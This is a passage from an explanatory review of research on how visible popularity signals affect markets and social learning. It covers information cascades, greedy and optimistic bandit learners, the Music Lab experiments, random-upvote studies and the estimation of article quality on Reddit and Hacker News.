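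A weaker signal therefore lets several items keep selling and keeps them in the right order, provided the list is sorted by quality, but it doesn't always increase sales. In one of the paper's examples, visitors buy an average of 0.83 items each when they respond to the counts with ρ = 0.5, and 0.86 when they see no counts, because the better product already had more appeal.

Sorting by quality may not maximize sales either. In another example, with ρ = 0.3 and one product far better than the other two, moving the worst product up to second place raises expected purchases from 0.80 to 0.92 per visitor. The mediocre product then distracts fewer visitors, and more try the best one.

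### Where the quality estimates come from

The proofs about quality ranking assume that the platform already knows each item's quality. Abeliuk and colleagues show how it could estimate quality from people's behaviour. A small group first tries every song without seeing any download counts. The platform then keeps updating the share of trials that end in a download:

estimated quality = (downloads in the initial sample + later downloads) / (initial trials + later trials)

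If 6 of the first 10 listeners download a song, its estimated quality is 0.6. If 30 of the next 90 do, the estimate falls to 36/100, or 0.36. Dividing downloads by the number of listeners is the same correction as dividing an answer's votes by the number of people who read it.

In simulations with ten initial trials per song, the estimates soon became accurate. The 50 songs needed 500 trials, which is few compared with the 20,000 listens that followed, but a catalogue of a million songs would need ten million. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate. For a song of quality 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16, so at first the platform would often rank it above a song of quality 0.6.

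The method works because the platform can see which trials end without a purchase. In the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the platform sees only users' choices and may be unable to separate quality from popularity. Many real platforms fall between these two cases, recording a click, for example, but not whether the person read the page.

The estimates also depend on popularity not affecting how people judge an item once they have tried it. If listeners download a song partly because thousands of others have, its ratio of downloads to trials will rise with its popularity. Abeliuk and colleagues state that their results still hold if downloads make a song seem better, but those results are about how many downloads the market produces. The ratio would no longer measure quality separately from popularity.

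## Learners who follow earlier choices or earlier results

In Gaeta and colleagues' market model, users could tell at once which of a few items was best. People who choose a programming library or a chatbot usually can't, so they look at what earlier users did. A download count shows only that others chose a library, while reviews also show how well it worked for them. Either can lead a crowd to settle on the wrong option.

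### When people see only choices

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another. Each person has some private information and sees what everyone before them chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any private information the next person could have. From then on, people make the same choice whatever their own information suggests.

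Suppose a library is equally likely to be good or bad, and each programmer forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Programmers who think the two possibilities equally likely toss a coin. The library is in fact good, but the first two programmers get the wrong impression:

| Programmer | Own impression | Earlier choices | Chance that the library is good, given both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
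| 1 | bad | none | 30% | reject |
| 2 | bad | 1 rejection | 16% | reject |
| 3 | good | 2 rejections | 43% | reject |
| 4 | good | 3 rejections | 43% | reject |

The third programmer can infer that the first had a bad impression. The second probably did too, but may have had a good one and rejected the library on the coin toss. Given both rejections, the chance that the library is good is 25%, and a good impression of the third programmer's own would raise it only to 43%. The third programmer would therefore reject the library whatever their impression, so the fourth programmer learns nothing new from this rejection. The fourth and everyone after are in the same position as the third. Of the next thousand programmers, about 700 will have a good impression, but all thousand will reject the library.

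If each impression is right with probability p, the chance that the crowd ends up in the correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The crowd's chance of getting the answer right is 63% for p = 0.6, 75% for p = 0.7 and 94% for p = 0.9, so a crowd of any size does only slightly better than one person alone. If people could see each other's impressions rather than just their choices, a large crowd would almost certainly get the answer right. Cascades start quickly. At p = 0.7, the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 0.04%.

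A cascade is based on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can break it. Suppose somebody publishes a favourable result from a test of the library that is also right 70% of the time. The next programmer with a good impression would then put the chance that the library is good at 64% and adopt it.

Banerjee independently described the same effect in 1992, in a model with a continuous range of options, exactly one of which pays off. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that the wide choice doesn't help in this model because a near miss earns nothing. People therefore copy a predecessor's exact choice instead of adjusting it slightly, and that choice may be wrong.

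When people lose less for being closer to the truth, finer choices can reveal more of what they know. In one of the survey's examples, people rate something whose true value is 0 or 1, and their loss is the square of their error. Their impressions are right 70% of the time. With three possible ratings, the first person picks 0.5 whatever their impression, because its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the value their impression suggests. Everyone else does the same, so nobody learns anything from the ratings. With five possible ratings, the typical error in the long run falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

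### When the herd ends up right

In the library example, no impression can be more than 70% convincing. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that a crowd may settle on the wrong option when the strength of private information is capped in this way. Without a cap, the crowd eventually settles on the right one.

Two examples from the survey illustrate the difference. In both, each person's private information is a number s between 0 and 1, and higher numbers are more common when the option is good. In the first example, the odds that the option is good are (1/2 + s) to (3/2 − s), which can never exceed 3 to 1. Once earlier choices imply odds of more than 3 to 1 against the option, nobody will try it. In the second, the odds are s to (1 − s), which have no upper limit. When the option is good, about one person in fifty has evidence of at least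 99 to 1 in its favour. Such a person can try the option despite a long run of rejections, and later people can infer that this person had strong evidence.

Even without a cap, learning can be so slow that it is hard to distinguish from no learning. According to the survey, if acquiring private information takes even a little money or effort, people also eventually stop acquiring it and the crowd stops learning.

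Learning can also stall when people have different preferences. In what Smith and Sørensen (2000) call "confounded learning", people keep making different choices, but those who come later can no longer learn anything decisive from the record. A newcomer can't tell whether an earlier user rejected a library because it was bad or because that user wanted something else.

### What search has to cost

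In *Social Learning with Costly Search* (Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2012), people can also test options themselves. They have no private information at first, but testing an option reveals its exact quality. The first test is free, and the cost of further tests varies from person to person. People can choose only options they have tested. The crowd is certain to find the best option in the long run if and only if search costs are not bounded away from zero, meaning that for any positive amount, however small, some people have a search cost below it.

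Suppose there are two libraries, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1. The first programmer tests one and finds a quality of 0.6. The other has a 0.4 probability of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is 0.2. Testing it therefore has an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The programmer tests it if this gain exceeds the exploration cost.

The second programmer sees that the first chose the 0.6 library, but can't tell whether the first tested the alternative and found it worse or never looked at it. Because the first may have found it worse, testing it is less valuable to the second, and each further programmer who chooses the same library lowers the value again. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the value of testing the alternative falls from 0.080 to 0.057, then 0.044, then 0.036. It never reaches zero, so there is always a chance that somebody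 with a very low cost will run the test. The chance that none of the first n programmers has tested the alternative is 3 / (3 + 2n), which is about 1.5% after 100 programmers and 0.15% after 1,000. If the alternative is better, the first person to test it will switch, and everyone after that will follow.

Now suppose costs run from 0.05 to 0.25 instead. The average cost rises only from 0.10 to 0.15, but testing stops once the value of testing falls to 0.05. A better alternative then has a 50% chance of never being discovered.

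The long-run outcome therefore depends on the cost for the people who find testing easiest, not the average cost. The rest of the cost distribution affects how long the discovery takes. In the published version, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016) show that with two options, the probability that late arrivals choose the worse one shrinks at a linear rate, as in the example with costs starting at zero. These results assume that one test reveals an option's quality. If a good library can fail on its first trial, one user willing to test it is not enough to establish that it is good.

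### When people also see results

With reviews and ratings, people don't have to guess why earlier people chose as they did. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. It has several options, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and each choice shows only whether the chosen option succeeded that time. Self-interested users who take the ratings at face value follow the greedy rule, which is to always choose the option with the best average so far.

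Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%, and people try each of them once. The four possible outcomes are:

| First result of A | First result of B | Probability | What happens under the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | everyone chooses B forever |
| succeeds | fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | everyone chooses A forever |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | whichever succeeds next wins forever |
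| succeeds | succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | either may win |

In the first row, A's average is zero. B's average will fall towards 50% but can never reach zero, so nobody tries A again. In the third row, if users break ties at random, B succeeds first 45% of the time. That adds 9 percentage points, so users get stuck on the worse option at least 29% of the time. Each user who is stuck loses 0.1 successes on average, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of users.

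The crowd fails here because nobody produces the missing information about A, even though everybody can see all the existing information. In a cascade, by contrast, people have useful information that others can't see.

### Why more early reviews don't solve the problem

One unlucky trial is an extreme case. If ten people try each option at the start, the chance that A fails all ten times is only 0.01%. But A still loses for good if its average starts out below 50% and B's average stays above A's. A's average is below 50% about 17% of the time with ten trials, and about 2% with 100. The chance of getting stuck this way is somewhat lower, since B's average must also stay above A's.

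A's average doesn't change while nobody tries A. If it stopped at 55%, B's average would eventually drop below that and users would return to A, but if it stopped at 45%, B's average could stay above it forever.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general lower bound on the probability of such failures. If each option starts with N₀ trials and the gap between the two success rates is small compared with 1/√N₀, the chance that nobody ever tries the better option again is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. A hundred times as many early trials would therefore reduce this bound only tenfold. When the gap is larger, the bound falls much faster, roughly exponentially in N₀ times the squared gap. Failures that persist despite many early trials therefore occur mostly when the options are similar in quality, so each user loses little.

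Real users don't always take averages at face value. Banihashem and colleagues also studied optimistic users, who add a bonus to options with few trials. An optimist scores an option as

average + √(η / number of trials)

up to a maximum of 1, where η measures how optimistic the user is. With η = 1, an option that failed its only trial gets a score of 1, while one with 50 successes in 100 trials gets 0.6. The optimist therefore gives the neglected option another chance. (Developers can use similar bonuses when training language models on preferences.)

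When optimistic users add a fixed bonus to each option's average, failure becomes less likely but remains possible however many users arrive. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, avoids this by increasing the bonus as the number of users grows, so the total loss grows only logarithmically with that number. Pessimistic users, who subtract a similar amount from each average, can fail in the same way as users who follow the averages.

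Banihashem and colleagues proved that a small fraction of optimists can protect the crowd almost as well as a whole population of optimists would. The optimists keep trying the better option until its average is reliable, and then the others follow the evidence. People with very low search costs play a similar role in Mueller-Frank and Pai's model.

### When one option's results reveal something about another

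In the example above, trying B gives users no information about A, but options are often related. For instance, if users knew that the two success rates add up to 110%, they could infer from B's 50% rate that A's is 60%, and they would switch to A.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly which relationships are enough when there is a finite list of possibilities. The greedy rule is sure to work in the long run only if learning the true success rate of any inferior option would prove that it is inferior. Otherwise there is a decoy, a false picture of the options in which an inferior option looks best and performs exactly as in reality.

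Suppose users know that the success rates of A and B are either 60% and 50%, or 40% and 50%. The first pair is correct, but A has a few early failures and users come to believe the second. They choose B, which succeeds half the time, as they expected. More trials of B can't correct their mistake, because B has the same success rate in both pairs. If the second pair were 40% and 70% instead, users who chose B would soon notice that it succeeded less often than they expected, and would switch to A.

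When the condition holds, any reasonable learning rule also succeeds, so the greedy rule works only on easy problems. Slivkins and colleagues show that it fails in almost all cases of several standard types of problem, including those in which similar options have similar success rates. They count the rule as failing if it has any chance, however small, of getting stuck forever after some set of early results. They also cite large experiments in which the greedy rule sometimes did well.

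### Varied users and large numbers of good options

Variety among users can replace deliberate exploration. If a chatbot is poor at most tasks but looks promising for legal questions, lawyers will try it out of self-interest, and other people may learn from their results. Several research groups have proved that the greedy rule works well when users are varied enough and quality depends linearly on their characteristics. Slivkins and colleagues found that the rule may fail when users vary too little, and that it fails in almost all cases when the only known pattern is that similar users get similar results.

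Variety among users produces useful evidence when people can see earlier results along with relevant facts about each user. In confounded learning, people see only earlier choices, and variety makes those choices harder to interpret.

The other exception is a market with a very large number of options, many of them nearly equal. An unlucky start can still eliminate a good option, but some of the others that are almost as good will start well. In one version of this result, the options' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are many more options than the square root of the number of users (for a million users, many more than a thousand). The average loss per user then shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Average quality is high in such a market, but faithfulness can be poor because users may abandon many excellent options after one or two bad results.

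### Users who explore for their own benefit

In the settings described so far, each user makes a single choice. But someone using a chatbot to write a CV may try several approaches and keep the best result, which gives them a reason to experiment. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) asked whether many short episodes of such experimentation add up to enough exploration for everybody.

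Two tries per user are enough to find the better option in a very simple case, where each of two options always gives the same result and users care only about the better of their two results. The first user then tries both. But when results are random and each try has even a small cost, the crowd can still settle on a worse option with any fixed number of tries per user. This is true whether users care about the total, the best or the worst of their results.

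Suppose A is known to succeed 60% of the time, while B has failed all three of its trials. A user who initially thought every success rate equally likely would now expect B to succeed 20% of the time. B would need six successes in a row to overtake A in this user's estimate, and the user puts the chance of that at about 0.5%. A user with only five tries who wants as many successes as possible therefore gains nothing by testing B. The next user sees the same record and reaches the same conclusion. Yet B could still be the better option, since an option that succeeds 80% of the time has a 0.8% chance of failing its first three trials.

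A user who kept making choices indefinitely would eventually have reason to test the alternatives. But each user makes too few choices for the test to be worthwhile, even if all users together make millions.

### How a planner can induce exploration

A platform can't force people to try an unpopular product, but it can influence what they know. In 2014, Kremer, Mansour and Perry began a line of research on platforms that hide the full record and give each user only a recommendation. Users follow the recommendation if they expect to do at least as well as they would by ignoring it.

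For example, suppose one try reveals an option's quality exactly. Option A's quality is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.7 or 0.9, with a mean of 0.6, and option B's is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, with a mean of 0.5. The first user chooses A because it has the higher mean.

If A turns out to be 0.7 and everyone can see this, nobody will ever try B, although there is a 50% chance that it is better. The platform can avoid this by hiding the result and announcing that it will recommend B to the second user whenever A is 0.2 or 0.7. When the second user hears "try B", they know only that A is one of those two values. A's expected quality is then (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45, which is below B's expected quality of 0.5, so they try B. From the third user on, the platform can recommend whichever option is better. When A is 0.7, these later users get an average quality of 0.8 instead of 0.7.

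This improvement can leave the second user worse off. When A is 0.7, trying B gives them 0.2 less on average, and they would have refused to try it had they seen A's result. The method also works only if A's result stays hidden from the second user, so it fails if the first user posts a review elsewhere.

Other researchers have studied platforms that leave the record public and pay people to explore. In this example, the platform would have to offer the second user a payment worth at least 0.2 when A is 0.7.

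## Experiments with people who see what others chose

A model needs an assumption about how people respond to each other's choices. Researchers can rarely test that assumption on a real platform, because the platform has only one history. If a song becomes a hit, nobody can rerun the year to see whether it would be a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by building a small music website, the Music Lab, and running eight copies side by side.

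### Eight copies of one market

The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, saw a menu of 48 songs by little-known bands. They could click on any song and rate it from one to five stars while it played. They could then download it for free and go back to the menu to try another.

The website randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", who also saw how many times each song had been downloaded in their world. Each world's counts started from zero and were kept separate, so people in one world could not influence people in another. If success depended only on the songs, all eight worlds should have ended up with similar hits.

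Salganik and colleagues did this twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person, so a song's download count did not affect its position. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first. The first experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing what others chose, and the second also gives popular songs more exposure.

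### Bigger hits that were harder to predict

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's download shares in two worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. The unpredictability figures below come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), and the other figures come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009).

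| | Experiment 1: grid in random order | Experiment 2: list sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
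| Unpredictability, eight worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. Some of that difference is sampling noise, but two random halves of the independent group differed by only 0.4 points.

The effect on inequality is clear, since every world was more unequal than the independent group, and every world with the sorted list was more unequal than any world with the grid. The effect on unpredictability is less certain. Salganik and Watts report that it was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the grid, but the p-value was about 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance. Besides the order of the songs, the experiments differed in layout, with a grid in one and a column in the other, and in the share of women, which rose from 36% to 74%.

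In the sorted list, people were about ten times as likely to listen to the top song as to one in the middle. Under the simulated market's rank rule, that would correspond to an α of about 0.7. The rule doesn't fit the bottom of the list, where the least popular songs got slightly more listens than expected. Their position probably caused this, since Krumme and colleagues found that the last song in the list also got extra listens in the independent group, where the order was random.

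Participants explored very little. They listened to fewer than four songs on average, and the median was one, so most of them could not have compared the songs and picked the best.

### How often the best songs won

Salganik and colleagues measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. They concluded that the best songs by this measure rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible.

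The ranking was more predictable than this suggests. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found that the same song came first in seven of the eight worlds with the sorted list. He also split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated the song rankings in each half with the quality ranking. For comparison, he did the same with random samples of downloads from the independent group. Averaged over the eight worlds, the correlations were:

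| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 1, independent samples | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, independent samples | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Faithfulness therefore improved over time, and van de Rijt argues that the correction was nearly complete by the end. His argument is convincing for the grid but less so for the sorted list, where a gap of 0.09 remained and one world's correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. However, the comparison with the independent samples is slightly biased against the worlds, because those samples are part of the data that define quality.

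Early listeners had no useful download counts to guide them through 48 unknown songs, so many missed the best ones. Later listeners could see which songs others had downloaded, and those songs were better than average.

Market shares were much harder to predict than ranks. Salganik and Watts calculated how well somebody who knew the independent group's choices could have predicted each song's share in a world with the sorted list. Knowing those choices reduced the total error by only 16% compared with guessing that all 48 songs would get equal shares. The best songs had the least predictable shares because they could become either modest successes or huge hits.

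Because participants were randomly assigned, these differences can be attributed to the download counts and the sorting. The experiment can't establish that the independent group's favourites were good in any deeper sense, since they were chosen by the same kind of people, most of them young Americans, and no music experts judged the songs. Salganik and Watts later called this measure "appeal" and noted that it was not necessarily the same as quality.

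### The same songs with a different crowd

In 2005, Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people recruited mainly by email from an earlier, unrelated study. These participants were older and more international, and they liked the songs less. The experiment had two worlds and one independent group.

Showing download counts and sorting songs by them again made success more unequal and less predictable, although the estimate of unpredictability rests on a single pair of worlds. Unpredictability seems to have been lower than with the younger crowd. Salganik and Watts suspect that this is because people in the two worlds listened to 7.2 songs on average, twice as many as before, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. That fits the market model of Gaeta and colleagues, in which more comparison brings the ranking closer to quality, but the two crowds differed in too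 many ways to isolate the cause.

However, the winners changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The correlation between the two crowds' preferences was only 0.37, even among people who chose independently.

A song's success with one crowd was almost useless for predicting its success with the other. Using a world from the new experiment to predict one from the earlier experiment reduced the error by 2% compared with guessing that all songs would get equal shares. Predicting in the opposite direction increased the error by 3%. One crowd's independent choices predicted the other's results better than its popularity counts did, because the counts reflected luck as well as that crowd's taste.

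Averaging over many worlds removes much of the luck, but a real platform has only one world. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all eight worlds, the grid and the sorted list produced very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93.

### Listening and downloading are separate choices

Participants in the Music Lab first chose which song to play and then, after hearing it, decided whether to download it. Krumme and colleagues argued that other people's downloads affected only which song participants chose to play.

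They defined a song's quality as the share of its listeners who downloaded it, and its appeal as how often people chose to play it, apart from the effect of its position. In the independent group, differences in appeal accounted for only about 1% of the variation in quality. Much of what Salganik and colleagues had counted as a song's quality therefore reflected how attractive people found its name on the menu. The download rate is closer to what people thought of the music, and in the first experiment its correlation with a song's average star rating was 0.87.

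Krumme and colleagues then simulated a trial-offer market. They fixed the chance of downloading a song after listening at the independent group's rate and adjusted only the weight of appeal relative to downloads. For the sorted list, the simulation gave an average Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the experiment, and an unpredictability of 1.2 points, compared with 1.3.

This is good evidence that a stable second step is enough to explain the results, but it doesn't prove that the counts had no effect on that step. The near-zero relationship between appeal and quality comes from people who saw no counts. A more direct check is to compare how often people downloaded the songs they played:

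| | Independent group | Worlds with visible counts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 29% | 30% |
| Experiment 2 | 39% | 40% |
| 2005 repeat | 14% | 19% |

In the first two experiments, the counts made almost no difference. In the third, people who saw the counts downloaded a third more of what they played. The counts may have led these people to better songs, or may have made the same songs seem more worth keeping. Separating these explanations would require comparing download rates for the same song when it is shown with different counts.

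If the second step is mostly stable, a platform that records both plays and downloads can estimate quality by dividing downloads by plays, as Abeliuk and colleagues proposed for trial-offer markets. The estimate could still be biased, since people who play a song because it is popular may have different tastes from those who choose it by its title.

Krumme and colleagues also ran their simulation of the sorted list for 100,000 plays, about 40 times as many as in a real Music Lab world. Downloads per 100 plays rose from about 39 to 51, so popularity was leading people to better songs. But the same song still had very different market shares in different worlds. Unpredictability fell only to 0.8 points, while without social influence it almost disappeared.

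### Turning the ranking upside down

Salganik and Watts tested a much larger error in a follow-up published in 2008. After a start-up period with true download counts, they showed new participants in two worlds a reversed ranking. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on.

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the false counts became self-fulfilling for some songs, but the best songs eventually recovered. Reversing the counts weakened the relationship between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads. A likely reason is that it sent people to songs they were less inclined to keep.

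In van de Rijt's reanalysis, the swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and its advantage then shrank in all 20. In most of these pairs, the better song received more downloads after the swap than the worse one. Among the later half of participants, even the song that had fallen from first place to last received more downloads than the song that replaced it, by 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other. The experiment ended before the displayed totals had fully caught up.

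In the simulated market of Ciampaglia and colleagues, by contrast, if two neighbouring items at the very top of the ranking swapped places, no difference in quality could reverse the swap. There, 1,000 items competed for the choices people made based on quality. The Music Lab had only 48 songs, and its participants could hear a song before deciding. Salganik and colleagues expected that adding more songs would make success more unequal and less predictable.

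### When a wrong leader stays ahead

A worse option keeps its share only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 95% of people so far have chosen an option that only 15% would choose on their own. If 55% of newcomers choose it after seeing the counts, the counts have had a strong effect, but the option's share still falls, so the next people see a weaker signal.

Van de Rijt found this pattern in a laboratory test of information cascades by Goeree and colleagues (2007). Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from, so the standard was a correct answer rather than shared taste. Each participant saw one ball in private and all the earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were also wrong. When 64% were wrong, 57% of the next guesses were. Participants relied on their own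 ball more than cascade theory predicts, so their guesses kept giving later participants new information.

To test whether such corrections are eventually complete, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and gave them seven choices between two options, such as two designs, two pieces of music or two environmental proposals. Among people who saw no counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. He then gave that option a false lead of about 93% and let new choices update the counts. The more popular option overtook it in all seven cases. Over the whole run, the share choosing the less popular option was within five percentage points of the share among people who saw no counts.

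In this version, both options were always on the screen, so the exploration cost was almost zero. In another version, with 550 people, an option's popularity affected whether newcomers saw it. The computer picked two earlier participants at random and offered each newcomer whatever those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded that option automatically.

This makes it much easier for a wrong leader to survive. Let x be the inferior option's share so far, and let c be the share of newcomers who pick it when they are offered both. The next recorded choice is the inferior option with probability

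x² + 2x(1 − x)c

This is at least x whenever c is at least 1/2. Because exposure depends on popularity, at x = 0.93 about 86% of newcomers see only the inferior option and 13% see both. The inferior option then keeps its share if half of that 13% choose it. If everybody saw both options, 93% of newcomers would have to choose it.

In two of the seven cases, 54% and 55% of the people with a choice picked the inferior option, and it stayed ahead. In the other five, between 35% and 43% picked it. People therefore sometimes followed the crowd enough to sustain the error when the alternative was hard to find, but not when it was easy to see.

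### Changing the order of the list

In the Music Lab's sorted list, a popular song had both a high count and a good position. Later experiments separated the effects of the two. Epstein and colleagues report that in work by Hogg and Lerman, position had twice as much influence as information about other people's choices. Similarly, in an experiment by Burghardt and colleagues on forum answers, the order mattered far more than the visible scores.

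*Taming the unpredictability of cultural markets with social influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) tested ranking rules in a market of science stories. The researchers randomly varied the ranking rule and whether participants could see other people's ratings. According to Epstein and colleagues' summary, the ranking rule affected unpredictability more than the visible ratings did. When the researchers ranked the stories by quality and showed the ratings, good stories became "blockbusters". This supports Van Hentenryck and colleagues' prediction that social influence can help the best items if popularity doesn't determine their position.

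A site that already sorts by votes could therefore reduce the influence of early luck without hiding the vote counts. It would still need an estimate of quality that doesn't depend on position.

Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on the Music Lab that found no evidence of social influence. They suggest that the set-up made participants concentrate more than people normally do when choosing songs or films. Paid raters who have to read every response in full may also concentrate this much, but someone browsing a long list probably doesn't.

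### One random upvote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a working news site where users discussed stories and voted on each other's comments. MIT News reported that it covered 101,281 comments over five months. As soon as a user posted a comment, the researchers randomly gave it one upvote, one downvote or no vote. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups came from the added vote, not from the comments' quality.

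The false upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by an average of 25%. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of readers would normally have upvoted a comment, 6.6% would do so after the false vote. A 25% increase in score from a single early vote could change the order of two comments of similar quality, but it would seldom put a poor comment above an excellent one.

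A false downvote had no lasting effect on a comment's score. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that falsely downvoted comments attracted more downvotes but even more upvotes, as if users were trying to correct an unfair score. Their final scores were slightly, but not significantly, higher than those of untouched comments. Both kinds of false vote led more people to vote.

On this site, undeserved praise lasted longer than undeserved criticism. Corrections need somebody who notices the mistake and can easily undo it. Readers who see a good comment with a score of −1 have an obvious reason to vote it up, but they have little reason to vote down a comment that is only slightly overrated. The effect also varied by topic and by whether a reader saw the opinions of friends or enemies, so the 25% figure may not apply to other sites.

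### When people create as well as choose

In all of these experiments, the items stayed the same whatever people thought of them. But on real platforms, people see what is popular and then make more things like it. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, with 1,008 participants and 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images.

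A participant saw up to 12 recent images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market. The goal was to make an image that later participants would pick. The researchers ran 128 separate markets for 60 generations each, with one new image per generation. They grouped the markets into pairs that started with the same image. In one market of each pair, participants could see how many times others had picked each image.

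Showing popularity made the images in a market more alike in their pixels, their ancestry and what they seemed to depict. It also slowed the movement towards new kinds of image, and the Gini coefficient for how often people picked each image rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

A separate group of 486 people rated every image for appeal, aesthetics and creativity. Up to generation 47, images from the markets with visible popularity received lower ratings for aesthetics and creativity, while the difference in appeal was small. In the last 12 generations, the gap shrank and may have reversed, though the evidence for a reversal is weak (p = 0.14 for both appeal and aesthetics).

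Gautheron and colleagues offer a possible explanation. People who saw popularity counts made smaller edits. They were less likely to turn an image into something completely different and more likely to extend an existing pattern. When most images are poor, large changes have a good chance of improving them, so cautious editing slows progress. Once the images are good, large changes are more likely to make them worse, so caution helps. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a simple simulation, but longer experiments with people are needed to show whether the late advantage is real.

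They also estimated how people decided which image to pick. Visible counts led more people to choose one of the most popular images, but this mostly replaced choices that had looked random. Choices based on the images themselves were about equally common in both conditions. In Ciampaglia and colleagues' market model, every increase in popularity bias reduces the share of choices based on quality. If popularity mainly replaces guessing, as it seems to have done here, it should harm the selection of existing items less than that model predicts.

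The effect on what people create could still be harmful. But participants who saw the counts also started from different images, so we can't tell from this design whether the counts themselves made them more cautious or the popular images led to smaller changes.

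## What platform records show: upvotes, model downloads and chatbot votes

Unlike the Music Lab, a working platform has no parallel worlds to compare, so researchers need an estimate of quality other than the raw popularity count to tell whether its popular items are good. They can adjust votes for how many people probably saw each item, test the items, or collect votes from people who don't know whose work they are judging.

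### Upvotes on news links

Reddit and Hacker News are websites where users post links and vote on them. Recent links with many upvotes appear first. Readers can explore by looking past the first page, which takes only some attention, but few do.

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. On Hacker News, an article's starting position had a large effect on how many upvotes it received. Stoddard compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of posting. Whether they started on the first page or a later one depended mainly on which other articles were in the ranking at the time. Those that started on the first page ended up with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

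To estimate quality, Stoddard asked what score each article would get if equally many people saw every article and nobody could see the votes. The sites' public pages don't reveal how many people saw an article, but articles move up and down the list, so the same article's votes can be compared across positions. The statistical model is

expected votes in ten minutes = exp(article + position + age + current score)

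where each term stands for the effect of that factor. Because the terms add up inside the exponential, each effect multiplies the number of votes. For example, an article might get six votes in a position that everyone sees, while another gets three in a position that only a quarter as many people see. With equal exposure, the second would get twelve votes, so it is twice as good by this measure.

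Stoddard checked the method on the Music Lab data. It used only the eight worlds with sorted lists and predicted the songs' downloads in the independent group well, but it underestimated the total.

The table shows the Spearman correlation of articles' estimated quality with their final scores and with their estimated number of views. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Names starting with "r/" are Reddit's topic forums.

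| | Quality and score | Quality and views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Mediocre articles rarely became the most popular, and very good ones rarely ended up with low scores, though articles of similar quality could end up with very different scores. Hacker News has no downvotes for articles, so weak ones can stay visible for longer, which may explain why quality predicted views less well there. But readers who saw the weak articles mostly didn't vote for them.

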